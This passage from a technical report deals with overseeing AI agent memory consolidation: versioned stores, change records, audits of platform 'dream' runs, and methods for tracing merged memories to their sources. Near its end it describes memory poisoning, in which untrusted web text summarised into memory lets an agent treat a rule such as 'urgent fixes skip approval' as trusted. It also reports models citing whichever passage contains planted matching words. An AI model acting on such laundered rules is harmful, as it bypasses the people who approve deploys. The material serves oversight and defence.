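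**Graphs of immutable revisions.** *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system from a company of the same name. Each entry has a series of revisions, which never change once written. Movable tags, such as "current", point to the revision in force. To update an entry, the system writes a new revision, links it to the old one with an edge called Supersedes, and moves the tag. Moving the tag back undoes the update. Kumiho also saves the history of each tag, so an operator can look up which revision the agent treated as current on a given date.

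Other edges record evidence (Derived_From) and dependence (Depends_On). If m3 turned out to be wrong, a query could find a release schedule that depended on it. This addresses the overseer's fifth question, about what a change later influenced. Park contrasts these edges with Letta's Git-backed memory, where updating one file doesn't show which other files rely on it.

The graph is reliable only if its edges are correct, and an agent or a consolidating model has to supply many of them. Kumiho's consolidation process also avoids the hardest operation, which is writing merged text. The model only recommends entries to retire, label or link. Park leaves such merges to future work because the outcome would depend on how a model interpreted the conflict.

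Kumiho does have useful safeguards. Operators can do a dry run, every run produces a report, and the process can't retire entries that a person has approved. It can retire at most half of the entries it assesses in one run, and Park recommends a limit of 20% to 30% for medical, legal and financial uses. Such a limit would stop a runaway process but not a single bad merge like m3. The design suits long-lived stores where conclusions build on one another, but it is probably excessive for a folder of preferences.

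### The minimum record for one change

Overseers need the same information under any of these designs. The list below combines fields from Infantado and Leroux with those needed to detect the seven faults of consolidation.

| Field | Value for the Dana and Lee merge | Why an overseer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Change ID and sequence number | Change 1042 | To put changes in order and notice gaps |
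| Time recorded | 2 June, 02:14 | To match the change to later actions |
| Operation | Merge | To pick out the riskiest changes |
| New entry and version, with text | m3, version 1 | To see what the agent now reads |
| Versions replaced, with text | m1 and m2, version 1 of each | To see what the merge lost, and restore it |
| Sources of the new text | m1 and m2, with links to the transcript passages behind them | To check the claim |
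| Everything the run read | m1, m2 and m4 | To find sources the model failed to list |
| How the system obtained the links | The model listed them | To judge how far to trust them |
| Who made the original claim | Dana, in both cases | To check that the person had the authority |
| Run, model and instructions | run-7, memory-model, instructions-v4 | To find other changes with the same cause |
| Responsible party | Platform team | To know whom to ask |
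| Scope and dates of validity | Production only; Lee until 14 June | To catch rules that spread or outlast their purpose |
| State | m3 active; m1 and m2 superseded | To know what the agent can retrieve |
| Support count | 2 | To check that no source disappeared |

The software can store the fields about the run once and refer to them from each change. The sequence number is necessary because clocks on different machines can show different times. Detecting later alteration would require an additional field, such as a signature.

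Validity dates should have their own field because a model can easily drop a date when it rewords a sentence. With 14 June stored separately, the system could have flagged m3 when the date passed. Some process still has to act on the date, though. In Infantado and Leroux's design, an entry stays active after its end date until someone or something explicitly changes its state.

### How a merge step lost its own records

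Fields help only if every later step copies them. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a case at IBM where one step did not. Their software, which runs in IBM's CUGA agent and its watsonx Orchestrate platform, extracts short lessons from an agent's past tasks and merges near-duplicates into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of separate lessons it is based on. The software uses these counts to choose which guidelines an agent receives.

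An earlier version of the merge step built the metadata for each new guideline from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped every other field, including the support count and a tag that another team relied on. The same could happen to any field a developer adds later, such as an end date, if nobody updates the merge code.

Because of a separate bug, the software counted a lesson twice when the model listed it twice within one merge. An automated code reviewer found the bug before any person did.

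The team's fix was to require that a merge leave total support unchanged:

total support before = total support after

Each raw lesson counts as one, so the support counts of the finished guidelines must add up to the number of lessons. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 had a support count of one, so the counts of the other 47 had to add up to 146. The software now reports both totals, and an automatic test catches later code changes that break this rule. If the model leaves a lesson out of its answer, the software carries that lesson over word for word.

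This check costs almost nothing and would catch both bugs, since a lost count lowers the total and a duplicate raises it. IBM's merge step never deletes lessons. In a system that also adds and deletes entries, the rule would become:

total after = total before + support added − support deleted

The totals could still match if one source were missing and another were counted twice. A stricter check would compare the lists of IDs and require every old entry to appear exactly once, as kept, merged or deleted.

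Neither check examines the wording. The merge of m1 and m2 would pass, because m3 has two sources and a support count of two. A different rule, from Jayaram and colleagues, might have prevented the merge. It lets the model merge two lessons only if following one is equivalent to following the other. Following m1 means asking Dana and following m2 means asking Lee, so the model should have kept both.

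A high support count doesn't make an entry true, either. One well-supported IBM guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest. Many episodes had produced the same lesson, and the counts didn't reveal the error. The team corrected the guideline by hand.

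The report also describes a failure that a change log alone would have missed. In the CUGA agent, one path through the code never called the function that writes to memory, although the plan included that step. A 50-task evaluation found no significant effect from memory, and the team discovered only later that the store had never grown. An empty log looks the same whether a run found nothing to change or never happened, so a system should record every run, including those that change nothing.

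### Keeping old entries away from the agent

One objection to keeping every version is that old entries can mislead the agent, and there is good evidence that they do. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which append-only memory scored 0.21 and no memory scored 0.31. The test ran 50 simulated streams of 160 tasks in which the correct tool changed partway through without notice. Append-only memory kept recommending the old tool. When user preferences reversed instead, it scored 0.138, against 0.837 with no memory.

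*When Memory Lies* (2026) found a similar effect in agents navigating a simulated space with deadly hazards. GPT-4o agents that trusted an outdated memory succeeded in 14.4% of trials and died in 74.4%. Agents without memory succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%.

However, TEPA, the system that did best in Zhou and colleagues' test, also kept its old entries. It scored 0.950 after the change of tools. TEPA gives each entry a key for the subject and a value for the claim. New evidence with the same key but a different value counts against the entry, and after enough of it the entry moves to an archive, which the agent doesn't search but an overseer can read. Without this mechanism, the score fell to 0.211. Old entries therefore did harm only when the agent could retrieve them. Overwriting them didn't solve the problem, since a store that replaced an old value only after the agent had succeeded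 with a new one scored 0.210.

TEPA estimates how likely an entry is to be still valid from its s confirmations and f contradictions:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA archives an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with ten confirmations would survive 24 contradictions. It therefore also archives an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which happens much sooner.

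The score of 0.950 came from an easy test, in which simple deterministic programs replaced a language model and every piece of evidence came with a clean key. In a separate test where a language model had to combine several facts to answer, TEPA scored only 0.040. *MoM* (2026) explains why marking old entries as superseded, a standard database technique, is harder in agent memory. The system has to work out the key from ordinary language, the model that decides what to replace makes mistakes, and the agent can read only part of the store.

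In Dana and Lee's case, a system that relies on keys could wrongly archive m1 as false, because the two notes give different names for who approves deploys. Both notes are true, but at different times. When two entries seem to conflict, *MEMOIR* (2026) asks a language model about them in three different ways and retires the older entry only if more than 60% of the verdicts (at least two of the three) favour replacement. It keeps the retired entry in case the two prove compatible under different conditions. If m1 were in such an archive, a single change of state would restore Dana's authority on 15 June.

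Keeping old entries in view can help an agent when facts don't change. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that add to their memory with agents that overwrite it. An error message the agent had received remained in 25.6% of the overwritten memories after two steps and in 0.8% after five. The overwriting agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agents that added to their memory.

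The best arrangement is therefore to give the agent a small, current store and the overseer a complete history. Several designs do this. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), inactive memories keep their identity and history but are never retrieved. Infantado and Leroux exclude superseded entries from ordinary searches by default. Kumiho filters out retired entries inside the database query, and operators need a separate setting to see them.

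An overseer should still test that ordinary searches don't return superseded memories. In Kumiho, a replaced revision stays searchable as long as any tag points to it, such as one marking the initial version. In one of Park's own case studies, a search returned a user's old and new colour preferences together. Old versions shouldn't be completely inaccessible, though, since the Hippocam agent did worse when it couldn't reopen its original records. An agent could reasonably be allowed to open an old version deliberately, as long as it is clearly labelled as superseded and ordinary searches never return it.

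## Auditing a consolidation run with the records a platform keeps

An overseer who uses a commercial platform can only use the records the platform keeps. These are often enough to reconstruct most of what a run did, but some expire and others were never complete. Before examining any changes, the overseer should check whether consolidation happened.

### Checking that consolidation ran

An agent can go for weeks without consolidating its memory and still seem to work normally. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found this in Lita, a companion chatbot agent they had built to form a relationship with each user. Nine of their colleagues at a Japanese IT company talked to it on Slack for about a month.

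Lita's long-term memory had three layers: facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. In the last two layers, observations started with a confidence score of 0.3. A new observation that matched an old one was supposed to merge with it and raise its score.

The audit compared Lita's descriptions of itself with its users' ratings, the log of everything it wrote to memory, and the code it ran on. Ikeda and Ishikawa marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The log contained 839 writes. All 253 facts about users had survived, and Lita had retrieved 39 of them more than once. None of the 586 writes to the other two layers had ever been merged. Every entry still had a confidence of 0.3.

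The cause was a faulty test for whether two entries matched. The software split each entry at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so each entry counted as one long word and the test could never find a match. The design also included a weekly consolidation step, but the deployed code never called it.

The model of each user's habits had room for three observations in each of four categories, and the software made room by dropping the entry with the lowest confidence score. Because every score was the same, it dropped the oldest entry instead. In total, it dropped 73.6% of the observations, leaving 12 of 61 for the user who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 for the user who talked to it least.

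The users' ratings gave little sign of this fault. On average they rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 66.7% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%, but only one of the nine agreed that conversations were making Lita change and grow. The nine were colleagues who mostly had short chats, so their ratings can't show how users in general would react. The evidence for the fault doesn't depend on this sample, because it comes directly from the code and the log.

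Ikeda and Ishikawa then replayed the 184 entries in Lita's account of itself, using GPT-4o to decide which ones matched. GPT-4o merged 47 when asked whether the new entry added anything about Lita, but only one when both entries had to record the same specific realisation. Two human coders who judged a sample of pairs on the first question agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An overseer can therefore tell from a log that merging never happened, but can't expect to learn from it how much merging there should have been.

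Simple checks would have revealed Lita's fault in the first week. One is to count writes, merges and surviving entries after every run, and to check whether scores that should change over time have changed. Another is to add a pair of obvious duplicates to a test store, in each language the agent uses, and see whether a run merges them.

Some software makes the first check harder. Neo4j's *Memory consolidation*, the documentation for a library that stores agent memory in a graph database, describes jobs that preview their changes by default. When the developer tells a job to apply its changes, the job also saves a record of the run. But a run that finds nothing to change gets no run ID, so the developer has to log it separately.

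### Auditing one dream

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, keeps enough records for a fairly thorough audit. Each memory is a text file with a path, such as /deploys/approver.md, and a store can hold up to 10,000 memories.

Before a dream starts, the overseer should save a list of every path in the input store and the hash of each file. The service supplies the hashes, so this doesn't require downloading the text. The list matters because a dream can take hours, and Anthropic doesn't describe any lock on the input store during that time. If an agent adds a note to the input store after the dream has copied it, a later comparison of the input and output stores will make it look as though the dream deleted the note. Anyone who adopts the output store will also lose that note.

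Next, the overseer saves the dream object, the service's record of the run. It lists the input store, the sessions (up to 100), the model, the developer's instructions, the output store and the session in which the dream ran. It also gives the start and end times, any error, and the number of tokens used. The token count is a rough check on how much the dream read. If the transcripts total two million tokens and the dream took in 300,000, including cached ones, it can't have read them all in full.

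The dream object identifies the stores and sessions only by ID. It is therefore of little use once someone has deleted them.

Suppose the release assistant from the previous section has 40 memories and a dream produces a store with 35. An overseer can sort the memories into four groups by comparing their paths and hashes.

| Result of the comparison | Group | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Same path, same hash | Unchanged | 26 |
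| Same path, different hash | Changed | 5 |
| Path only in the input store | Removed | 9 |
| Path only in the output store | Added | 4 |

The unchanged, changed and removed memories should total the 40 in the input, and the unchanged, changed and added ones should total the 35 in the output. The overseer can ignore the 26 unchanged memories, which leaves 18 differences to explain.

Two of them probably come from the dream moving a note to another folder, because one removed file and one added file have the same hash. For the rest, the overseer has to read the text and the transcript of the dream, which the service archives when the run ends. The transcript can show each file the model opened or wrote, in order. In this example, it leads to the following account.

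| What the dream did | Removed | Added | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved a note to another folder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged the notes about Dana and Lee into a new one | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged three notes about failed tests into a new one | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged a note about Fridays into an existing note | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Updated four notes | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Added a lesson from the sessions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
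| Deleted two notes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The 18 differences come from 11 operations. The merge about Fridays is the easiest to miss, because in the comparison it looks like a routine update and an unrelated deletion.

A changed file also needs a line-by-line comparison, since one file can contain many facts. If a dream merges two facts within one file, the service still counts the result as one changed memory.

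The transcript may show that the model read the notes about Dana and Lee shortly before writing the new one, but the model may have read 30 other files by then as well. The overseer therefore has to infer the link from the order of events and the wording. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the archived transcript includes everything the dream's sub-agents read and wrote.

The saved instructions help explain deletions. In Anthropic's example, the instructions are to focus on coding-style preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes. If one of the two deleted notes was about debugging, the dream may have been following its instructions.

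The overseer can then adopt the output, correct it or discard it. Adopting it means attaching it to future sessions, while sessions already under way keep the store they started with. To restore Lee's end date, someone would have to edit the new note in the output store directly, because instructions steer a dream's general approach and usually have no effect when they ask for a change to a particular sentence.

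After the switch, it is safer to leave the original store in place, with no agent writing to it, until the new one has proved reliable. The team can then archive or delete the original, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* suggests doing after the switch. Deleting a store also deletes its history, so the team could no longer compare it with the new one. Archiving preserves the contents but is permanent, and an archived store can't be attached to new sessions. If the dream turned out to be bad, the team would have to copy the old memories into a new store.

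### Where Claude's records are thin

The comparison above works because the dream did not modify its input store, which is the default. Anthropic's guide to dreams describes the input store as never modified, but Anthropic's *Create a Dream*, the reference page for starting a run, adds "by default", and Anthropic's description of the output mentions a setting called update_existing. With that setting, the output store is the input store, so there is no untouched original to compare with and no chance to discard the result before agents use it. Unless the team saved a copy first, the overseer has to rely on memory versions.

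Each version records its text, path, hash and time, along with the session, user, API key (a program's credential) or service account that made the change. Anthropic's *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, the Korean edition of the reference page for listing versions, describes filters for session, date and type of change. Filtering by the dream's session ID should therefore list its edits, provided the service attributes them to that session, as it does with an ordinary agent's edits.

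In Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the only types of change are "created", "modified" and "deleted". The merge of the notes about Dana and Lee would appear as one creation and two deletions, with no documented field connecting the three.

Old versions also expire. The service keeps each version for at least 30 days after it was written, and keeps the recent versions of a live memory for longer. Deleting a memory doesn't restart the 30 days. Suppose Dana's note dates from April and a dream deletes it in place on 2 June. The version with the text is already more than 30 days old and no longer belongs to a live memory, so the service can remove it immediately. The deletion is recorded as a new version, a tombstone with no text or hash. A team that uses update_existing should export the whole store before each run, and any team that wants a longer history has to export versions regularly.

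Anthropic's documentation describes the dream as cloning the input store but doesn't specify whether the clone includes earlier versions of each memory. If the clone leaves them out, a team that adopts a new output every night will restart every memory's history each time. To trace one note back through ten dreams, the team would have to keep all ten earlier stores. A team can check this by editing a memory twice in a test store, running a dream and listing the versions in the output.

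A failed or cancelled dream leaves its partial output behind as an ordinary store. Because this store began as a copy of the input, it can look complete even if the dream stopped partway. For example, it might contain both a merged note and the notes the dream was about to delete. Software that attaches outputs automatically should first check that the dream's status is "completed".

People can remove text from the history through redaction, which is meant for cases such as a leaked password. Redaction erases a version's text, path, size and hash but keeps the time, the original writer and who redacted it. Agents can't redact, and no one can redact the current version of a live memory without first replacing or deleting it. If a dream has copied the password into a new store, someone has to remove it there too.

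Finally, the documented dream object doesn't record who started the run or which version of Anthropic's pipeline carried it out. The feature is still in research preview, so two dreams with the same model and instructions could differ because Anthropic changed the software between them.

### What other platforms show

ChatGPT's users can see much less. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system in June, describes a background process that draws on past chats to keep memories up to date. For instance, after a trip to Singapore, it changes a memory that the user is going into one that the user went. Users can review and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the summary may leave out details the system treats as less relevant. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalised response, but that list may also be incomplete.

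The help page describes no record of what a dreaming pass changed. It mentions version history only as a feature some users may have for saved memories, the older list of separate items. A user who reads the summary every week might notice that something has disappeared, but couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had forgotten it or stopped displaying it.

Mem0, a company that sells memory software for agents, handles merges better than Claude's versions, which don't link a merged memory to its replacement. Mem0's *Dream*, the documentation for its background consolidation, describes three actions. Merging combines a duplicate with a fuller memory, superseding marks a fact as outdated, and synthesis writes a new memory about a pattern across several old ones. Merged and superseded memories stay in the store with a link to their replacement, which is a field called `replacement_memory_id` in Mem0's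 announcement of the feature. Each pattern links to the memories it came from.

Most restatements of a known fact never become separate memories in Mem0, so the store doesn't show how often a user repeated something. Ordinary searches also return superseded memories, labelled as such, unless the developer asks for current ones only. Developers should usually do so, because agents did badly in tests when they could retrieve outdated entries. The page for reviewing Dream's activity requires a Pro or Enterprise plan, although the documentation lists merging and superseding as always on for every plan.

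OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps the most explicit record of each run. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a nightly process, on by default, that selects short notes worth keeping and works out how they fit into the main memory file, MEMORY.md. The model only decides which notes to add, merge or supersede. Ordinary software then builds the file from the original notes, so the model cannot invent a merged sentence. Each note promoted to MEMORY.md carries a reference to the file and lines it came from, though the reference could become wrong if someone later edits the source file.

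Before each rewrite, OpenClaw saves the old MEMORY.md in a database. Afterwards it writes the number of additions, merges and superseded entries to a diary file, with short excerpts of the changes. It rejects any rewrite that would lose more than 25% of the existing entries. It also excludes notes whose recorded source is untrusted before the model sees them, which guards against outside text becoming a trusted rule as long as the source labels are right. An operator can preview promotions before applying them, but the nightly run doesn't wait for approval.

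Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's platform for building agents, also consolidates memories automatically. According to Microsoft's overview, a language model merges similar memories and resolves conflicting facts. When a developer's program submits a conversation, the service returns a list of the resulting operations. Microsoft's guide, *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)*, shows a type, a memory ID and the text for each operation. Its example code doesn't show the text that an operation replaced or the conversation passage that led to it, and the guide describes no version history. A team that wants an audit trail has to save each list as it arrives.

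Foundry can delete memories automatically after a set period, but consolidating a memory restarts that period. An old claim can outlast its intended lifetime if the service keeps merging it with newer ones. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an October article on designing agent memory, makes the application responsible for classifying where a proposed memory came from and deciding whether to store it. Microsoft's tracing system can log when an agent creates, updates or deletes a memory, which helps establish the timeline but doesn't replace the missing sources.

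The table summarises what each company documents. "None documented" means that the documentation describes no such feature, though one may exist.

| Platform | Diff of a run | Source links | Approval before use | Retention of old text | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Two stores to compare, by default | No link between merged memories; a transcript of the run | Developer decides whether to attach the output, by default | Original store until someone deletes it; versions for at least 30 days | Reattach the original store, or write an old version back by hand |
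| ChatGPT | None documented | Sources under some responses, possibly incomplete | None documented | No period given for old summaries; logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days | Version history for some users' saved memories only |
| Mem0 | List of merged and superseded memories, on Pro and Enterprise plans | From old memory to replacement, and from pattern to sources | None documented for each change; synthesis is optional | Kept, with no time limit given | No restore command documented, but the old text remains |
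| OpenClaw | Counts and excerpts, plus the saved earlier file | File and line numbers | Optional preview; none for nightly runs | No period given for saved files | Earlier file available; no restore command documented for it |
| Microsoft Foundry | List of operations for each update | None documented | None documented | No old versions documented; current memories may expire | None documented |

Claude's default mode is the best of these for reviewing a whole run before it takes effect, while Mem0 and OpenClaw make individual merges easier to trace. This comparison relies on the companies' descriptions of their own products, and a designed feature may not run in practice, as with the consolidation step in Lita's design that never ran. An overseer should therefore test the important features, above all rollback, on a small store. On Claude, Mem0, OpenClaw and Foundry, developers can also read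 the stored memories, so saving a copy before each run would fill many of the gaps in the table.

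## Tracing a memory back to its sources

Saved copies of a memory store show an overseer what a merged note replaced, but rarely which old notes or transcripts it came from. Software can't log that link the way it logs which files are opened, because the consolidating model reads its instructions, the old entries and the transcripts as one long text. Any part of that text can affect any word the model writes, and the model doesn't list the parts that did. The system therefore has to prompt the model to list its sources or estimate them from outside the model, preferably during the run, while the exact input is still available.

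Wang and colleagues rank agent-declared links as the weakest kind. OpenClaw avoids the problem because ordinary software, not the model, writes its memory file.

Some methods give a yes or no for each source, while others give an attribution weight, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how much the source influenced the new entry.

### Asking the model that wrote the entry

The simplest method is to have the model list its sources beside each new entry, which adds a few words to the output. But the model may write the entry first and then attach whichever source looks closest.

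Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily this happens. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and had it end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article was still among the passages.

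The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model did no better overall. These rates measure how often a citation follows matching words, not how often citations are wrong in ordinary use, and larger models may do better. But a memory store that needs consolidating is full of near-copies, so the same mistake is easy to make there.

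Reading a memory's cited source doesn't show whether the agent used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a source can support a sentence even if the model didn't use that source to write it, and that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal this.

### Linking everything the model could see

A system can instead link each new entry to everything in the model's context and give every link a weight of 1. This requires only a complete log, and it can't miss a source that the log contains. For m3 ("Lee approves deploys"), which run-7 merged from Dana's note m1 and Lee's note m2, the system would link to m1, m2 and the unrelated note about Fridays. One extra source does little harm, but a dream over 100 sessions could link every new note to all 100. Overseers can still use the list to rule out sources that aren't on it.

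### Asking a second model

A second model can read the sources and the new text and judge which sources mattered. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested this on records of agents at work in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. A typical question was which earlier step had supplied the reservation number for a cancellation. On 1,041 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right step 60.4% of the time, GPT-4.1 57.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 40.5%. The models averaged between 10.5 and 36.9 seconds per question. Current frontier models are newer and may well do better.

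The study also shows why the question should be narrow. When an agent cancels a booking, the decision may depend on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. Similarly, both old notes are about approving deploys, but the name "Lee" in m3 comes only from m2, and a question about m3 as a whole would obscure that difference.

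*MaxShapley* (2025), which studies how to credit the sources behind AI search answers, found that the order of the sources affects their scores. In a 30-question test, one model's agreement with the correct sources was 0.12 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when those sources came first than when the order was random. Shuffling the sources keeps any one of them from always benefiting from its position. Several scoring methods also gave irrelevant sources tiny positive scores, so it is risky to treat every positive score as a link.

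### Measuring influence inside a model

The most direct test of influence is to remove a source and measure how much less probable the new text becomes. This takes many model runs, 41 to 64 per question in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried using the model's attention weights as a substitute that needs less computation. A language model computes these numbers as it writes, and they control how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads. Averaging across all the heads works for some models and fails badly for others, because the heads do different jobs. In one example, a model had to find the shortest of a player's field goals in a football report. One head's weights were concentrated on the three distances, while those of two other heads were concentrated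 on unrelated parts of the report.

Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

score of a source = sum over heads of (learned coefficient × attention to that source)

AT2 learns the coefficients once for each model from a set of removal tests. After that, scoring a new text takes little extra work, and the scores are about as reliable as those from fresh removal tests. But AT2 needs the model's internal numbers, which companies generally don't provide if they offer the model only through an online service.

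Liu and colleagues got around this by using small open models as stand-ins. They measured how strongly each earlier step affected a stand-in's preference for the action the agent took. A combination of three stand-ins identified the right source 64.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best large model, and took 7.4 seconds. This method finds the step that seems to best explain the action, but it doesn't show what happened inside the agent's own model.

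None of these methods deals well with knowledge the model already had. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested four attribution methods and found that they couldn't separate this knowledge from information in the context. A consolidating model might add general advice that appears in no transcript, and the method could still attribute it to one.

### Matching each sentence to a passage

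*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lenovo system that works from the text alone and runs alongside the agent without slowing it down. For each sentence the agent writes, the system searches each input document for the stretch of words closest in meaning. It then compares the whole sentence with the best stretch from each document and picks the closest. It uses the similarity score as its confidence in that source and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one real session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

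Picking one stretch of text per document prevents a bias toward long documents. A web page with thousands of sentences is much more likely than a two-sentence prompt to contain a close match by luck. The same bias would favour a long transcript over a one-line note.

In a test on Chinese web questions, LMLineage correctly labeled 66% to 79% of sentences as coming from the user, the web or the model, depending on which model had written them. Comparing each sentence with every input sentence labeled only 41% to 57% correctly and took at least 17 times as long. In longer sessions, LMLineage's accuracy was 55% to 63%, and it took about a second per turn on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the median job took 8.7 seconds and the largest took 168 seconds.

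The evidence is thin because the labels cover only 71 sentences, a language model helped to produce them, and the researchers reused them to score other models' answers. The confidence figures also differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, so an overseer shouldn't read "72%" as a probability. The links can still help tidy up memory. When an agent summarised a session into memory, LMLineage traced several draft sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent sees every time anyway, so someone could delete those sentences from the draft.

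The table compares the methods. The error figures come from different tasks, so they show each method's weakness and not a ranking.

| Method | Extra cost | Measured error | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own citations | A few words of output | Citation followed planted words for 3% to 15% of sentences | An instruction to cite |
| Everything in context | None | Includes every unused source | A complete log of what the model read |
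| Second model's judgement | 10.5 to 37 seconds | Wrong source for 40% to 59% of questions | Access to any capable model |
| Removal tests on small stand-in models | About 10 to 16 seconds | Wrong first choice for 55% to 68% of questions | An open model |
| Three stand-in models, combined | 7.4 seconds | Wrong source for 36% of questions | Open models |
| Learned attention (AT2) | Training once per model, then little | About the same as removal tests | The writing model's internal numbers |
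| LMLineage | About 1 to 15 seconds per turn on a graphics processor | Wrong type of source for 21% to 45% of sentences | The text of all inputs and outputs |

Most overseers would do well to log everything the model reads, have it cite its sources, and check risky-looking changes with a slower method.

### How a merged entry inherits its parents' links

A note's links to its sources can be correct when a system first saves it, then disappear when the system merges it with another note. Zhu and Wu (2026) compared eleven memory systems, including their own, in *Agent Zero Memory*. By their account, Mem0 loses provenance when it updates a memory, Memobase deletes the source messages, and Mastra keeps no links after it rewrites its log. They say Zep, Hindsight and ByteRover keep links to the sources. Zhu and Wu work for a competitor of these companies, and their description of Mem0 doesn't fit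 its newer Dream feature, which keeps the memories it merges.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, present a better way to handle merges. Their system, TierMem, stores raw conversations in pages of about 1,000 tokens that never change. Above these it keeps short summaries, each with pointers to the pages behind it. To answer a question, the agent searches the summaries first. A small model called a router decides whether they contain the answer, and if they don't, the agent opens the linked pages and searches further if necessary. TierMem can then save what the agent found as a new summary or merge it into an old one. A merged summary keeps the pointers from both sides:

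links of merged entry = links of old entry ∪ links of new evidence

Suppose m1 came from page 12 and m2 from page 31. Their merger, m3, would point to both pages. An overseer who opened page 31 would find that Lee's role ended on 14 June, which m3 doesn't mention. If a later run merged m3 with a note from page 40, the result would point to all three pages. An overseer can go directly from a memory to the original text, however many merges have taken place. But the list of pages can only get longer, and it doesn't show which page each word came from.

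In TierMem, the model supplies a quotation with each fact, and ordinary software finds the page that contains it. If no page matches, the software looks for shared keywords, which is less reliable. Because the model doesn't supply the page numbers, it can't invent them, and the lookup adds almost no overhead.

The researchers tested TierMem on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations.

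| What the agent could use | LoCoMo accuracy | LongMemEval accuracy | Time per LoCoMo question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 67.8% | 1.2 s |
| Summaries, with raw pages when the router asked for them | 85.1% | 75.2% | 6.8 s |
| Raw pages every time | 87.3% | 80.8% | 17.2 s |

On LoCoMo, the agent recovered most of the accuracy lost to summaries once it could open the originals. Of the 378 questions that the summaries-only version got wrong, 41% failed because the information was missing and 29% because it had become too general, such as "her home country" instead of "Sweden". The paper reports that the router cut input tokens by 54% compared with reading raw pages every time, but the saving is 46% when the router's own input tokens are included.

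The pointers made little difference to the answers. Without them, accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 85.1% to 83.6%, a difference of about 23 of 1,540 questions. Among the questions where both versions opened raw pages, the system answered 31 correctly only with pointers and 25 only without them, a gap that could easily be chance. The pointers are useful mainly because a person can follow them.

The main tests had merging switched off. In a separate test, TierMem went through the same LoCoMo questions three times and updated its summaries between rounds. The number it answered correctly from summaries alone rose from 819 to 1,063, while overall accuracy stayed at about 85%. Repeating the same questions is the best case for such updates, and the test did not check whether the inherited pointers were right.

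### Passing distrust along the links

A system can also use source links to limit what an agent does. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) addresses text from an untrusted source that an agent summarises into its own memory. The summary is in the agent's words, so a later session may treat it as the agent's own knowledge and act on it. The paper's system, MemLineage (unrelated to LMLineage), carries a warning label from the source to everything derived from it. It blocks sensitive actions, such as payments and emails, that are based on a labelled entry.

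Each entry is a record with the following fields:

- an ID, the text, the time, and a random number used only once
- the writer, which can be the user, an agent, a tool or an outside party
- hashes of the original source data and of the prompt at the time of writing
- a trust level
- a list of parent entries, with an attribution weight for each
- the writer's digital signature, which covers all the other fields

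The system also adds each record to a Merkle log, a structure that makes later changes detectable. Trust levels run from 0, the most trusted, to 3, the least. Level 0 entries are trusted, level 1 entries are derived from trusted entries, level 2 entries are derived from untrusted ones, and level 3 entries are external.

The lineage graph has an arrow to each new entry from every entry that was in the model's context. MemLineage can set the weights by giving everything in context a 1, by asking a second model, or by reading attention. It then works out the trust level of a new entry c from its parents p:

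trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p,c) > τ] × trust(p)

The term in brackets equals 1 if the parent's weight w is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore gets the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds τ.

Suppose the release assistant merges Dana's note about production deploys with a note saved from an outside web page. In the merged note, Dana approves deploys but urgent fixes can skip approval.

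| Parent | Trust level | Weight | Contribution if τ = 0.3 | Contribution if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's note | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Note from the web page | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
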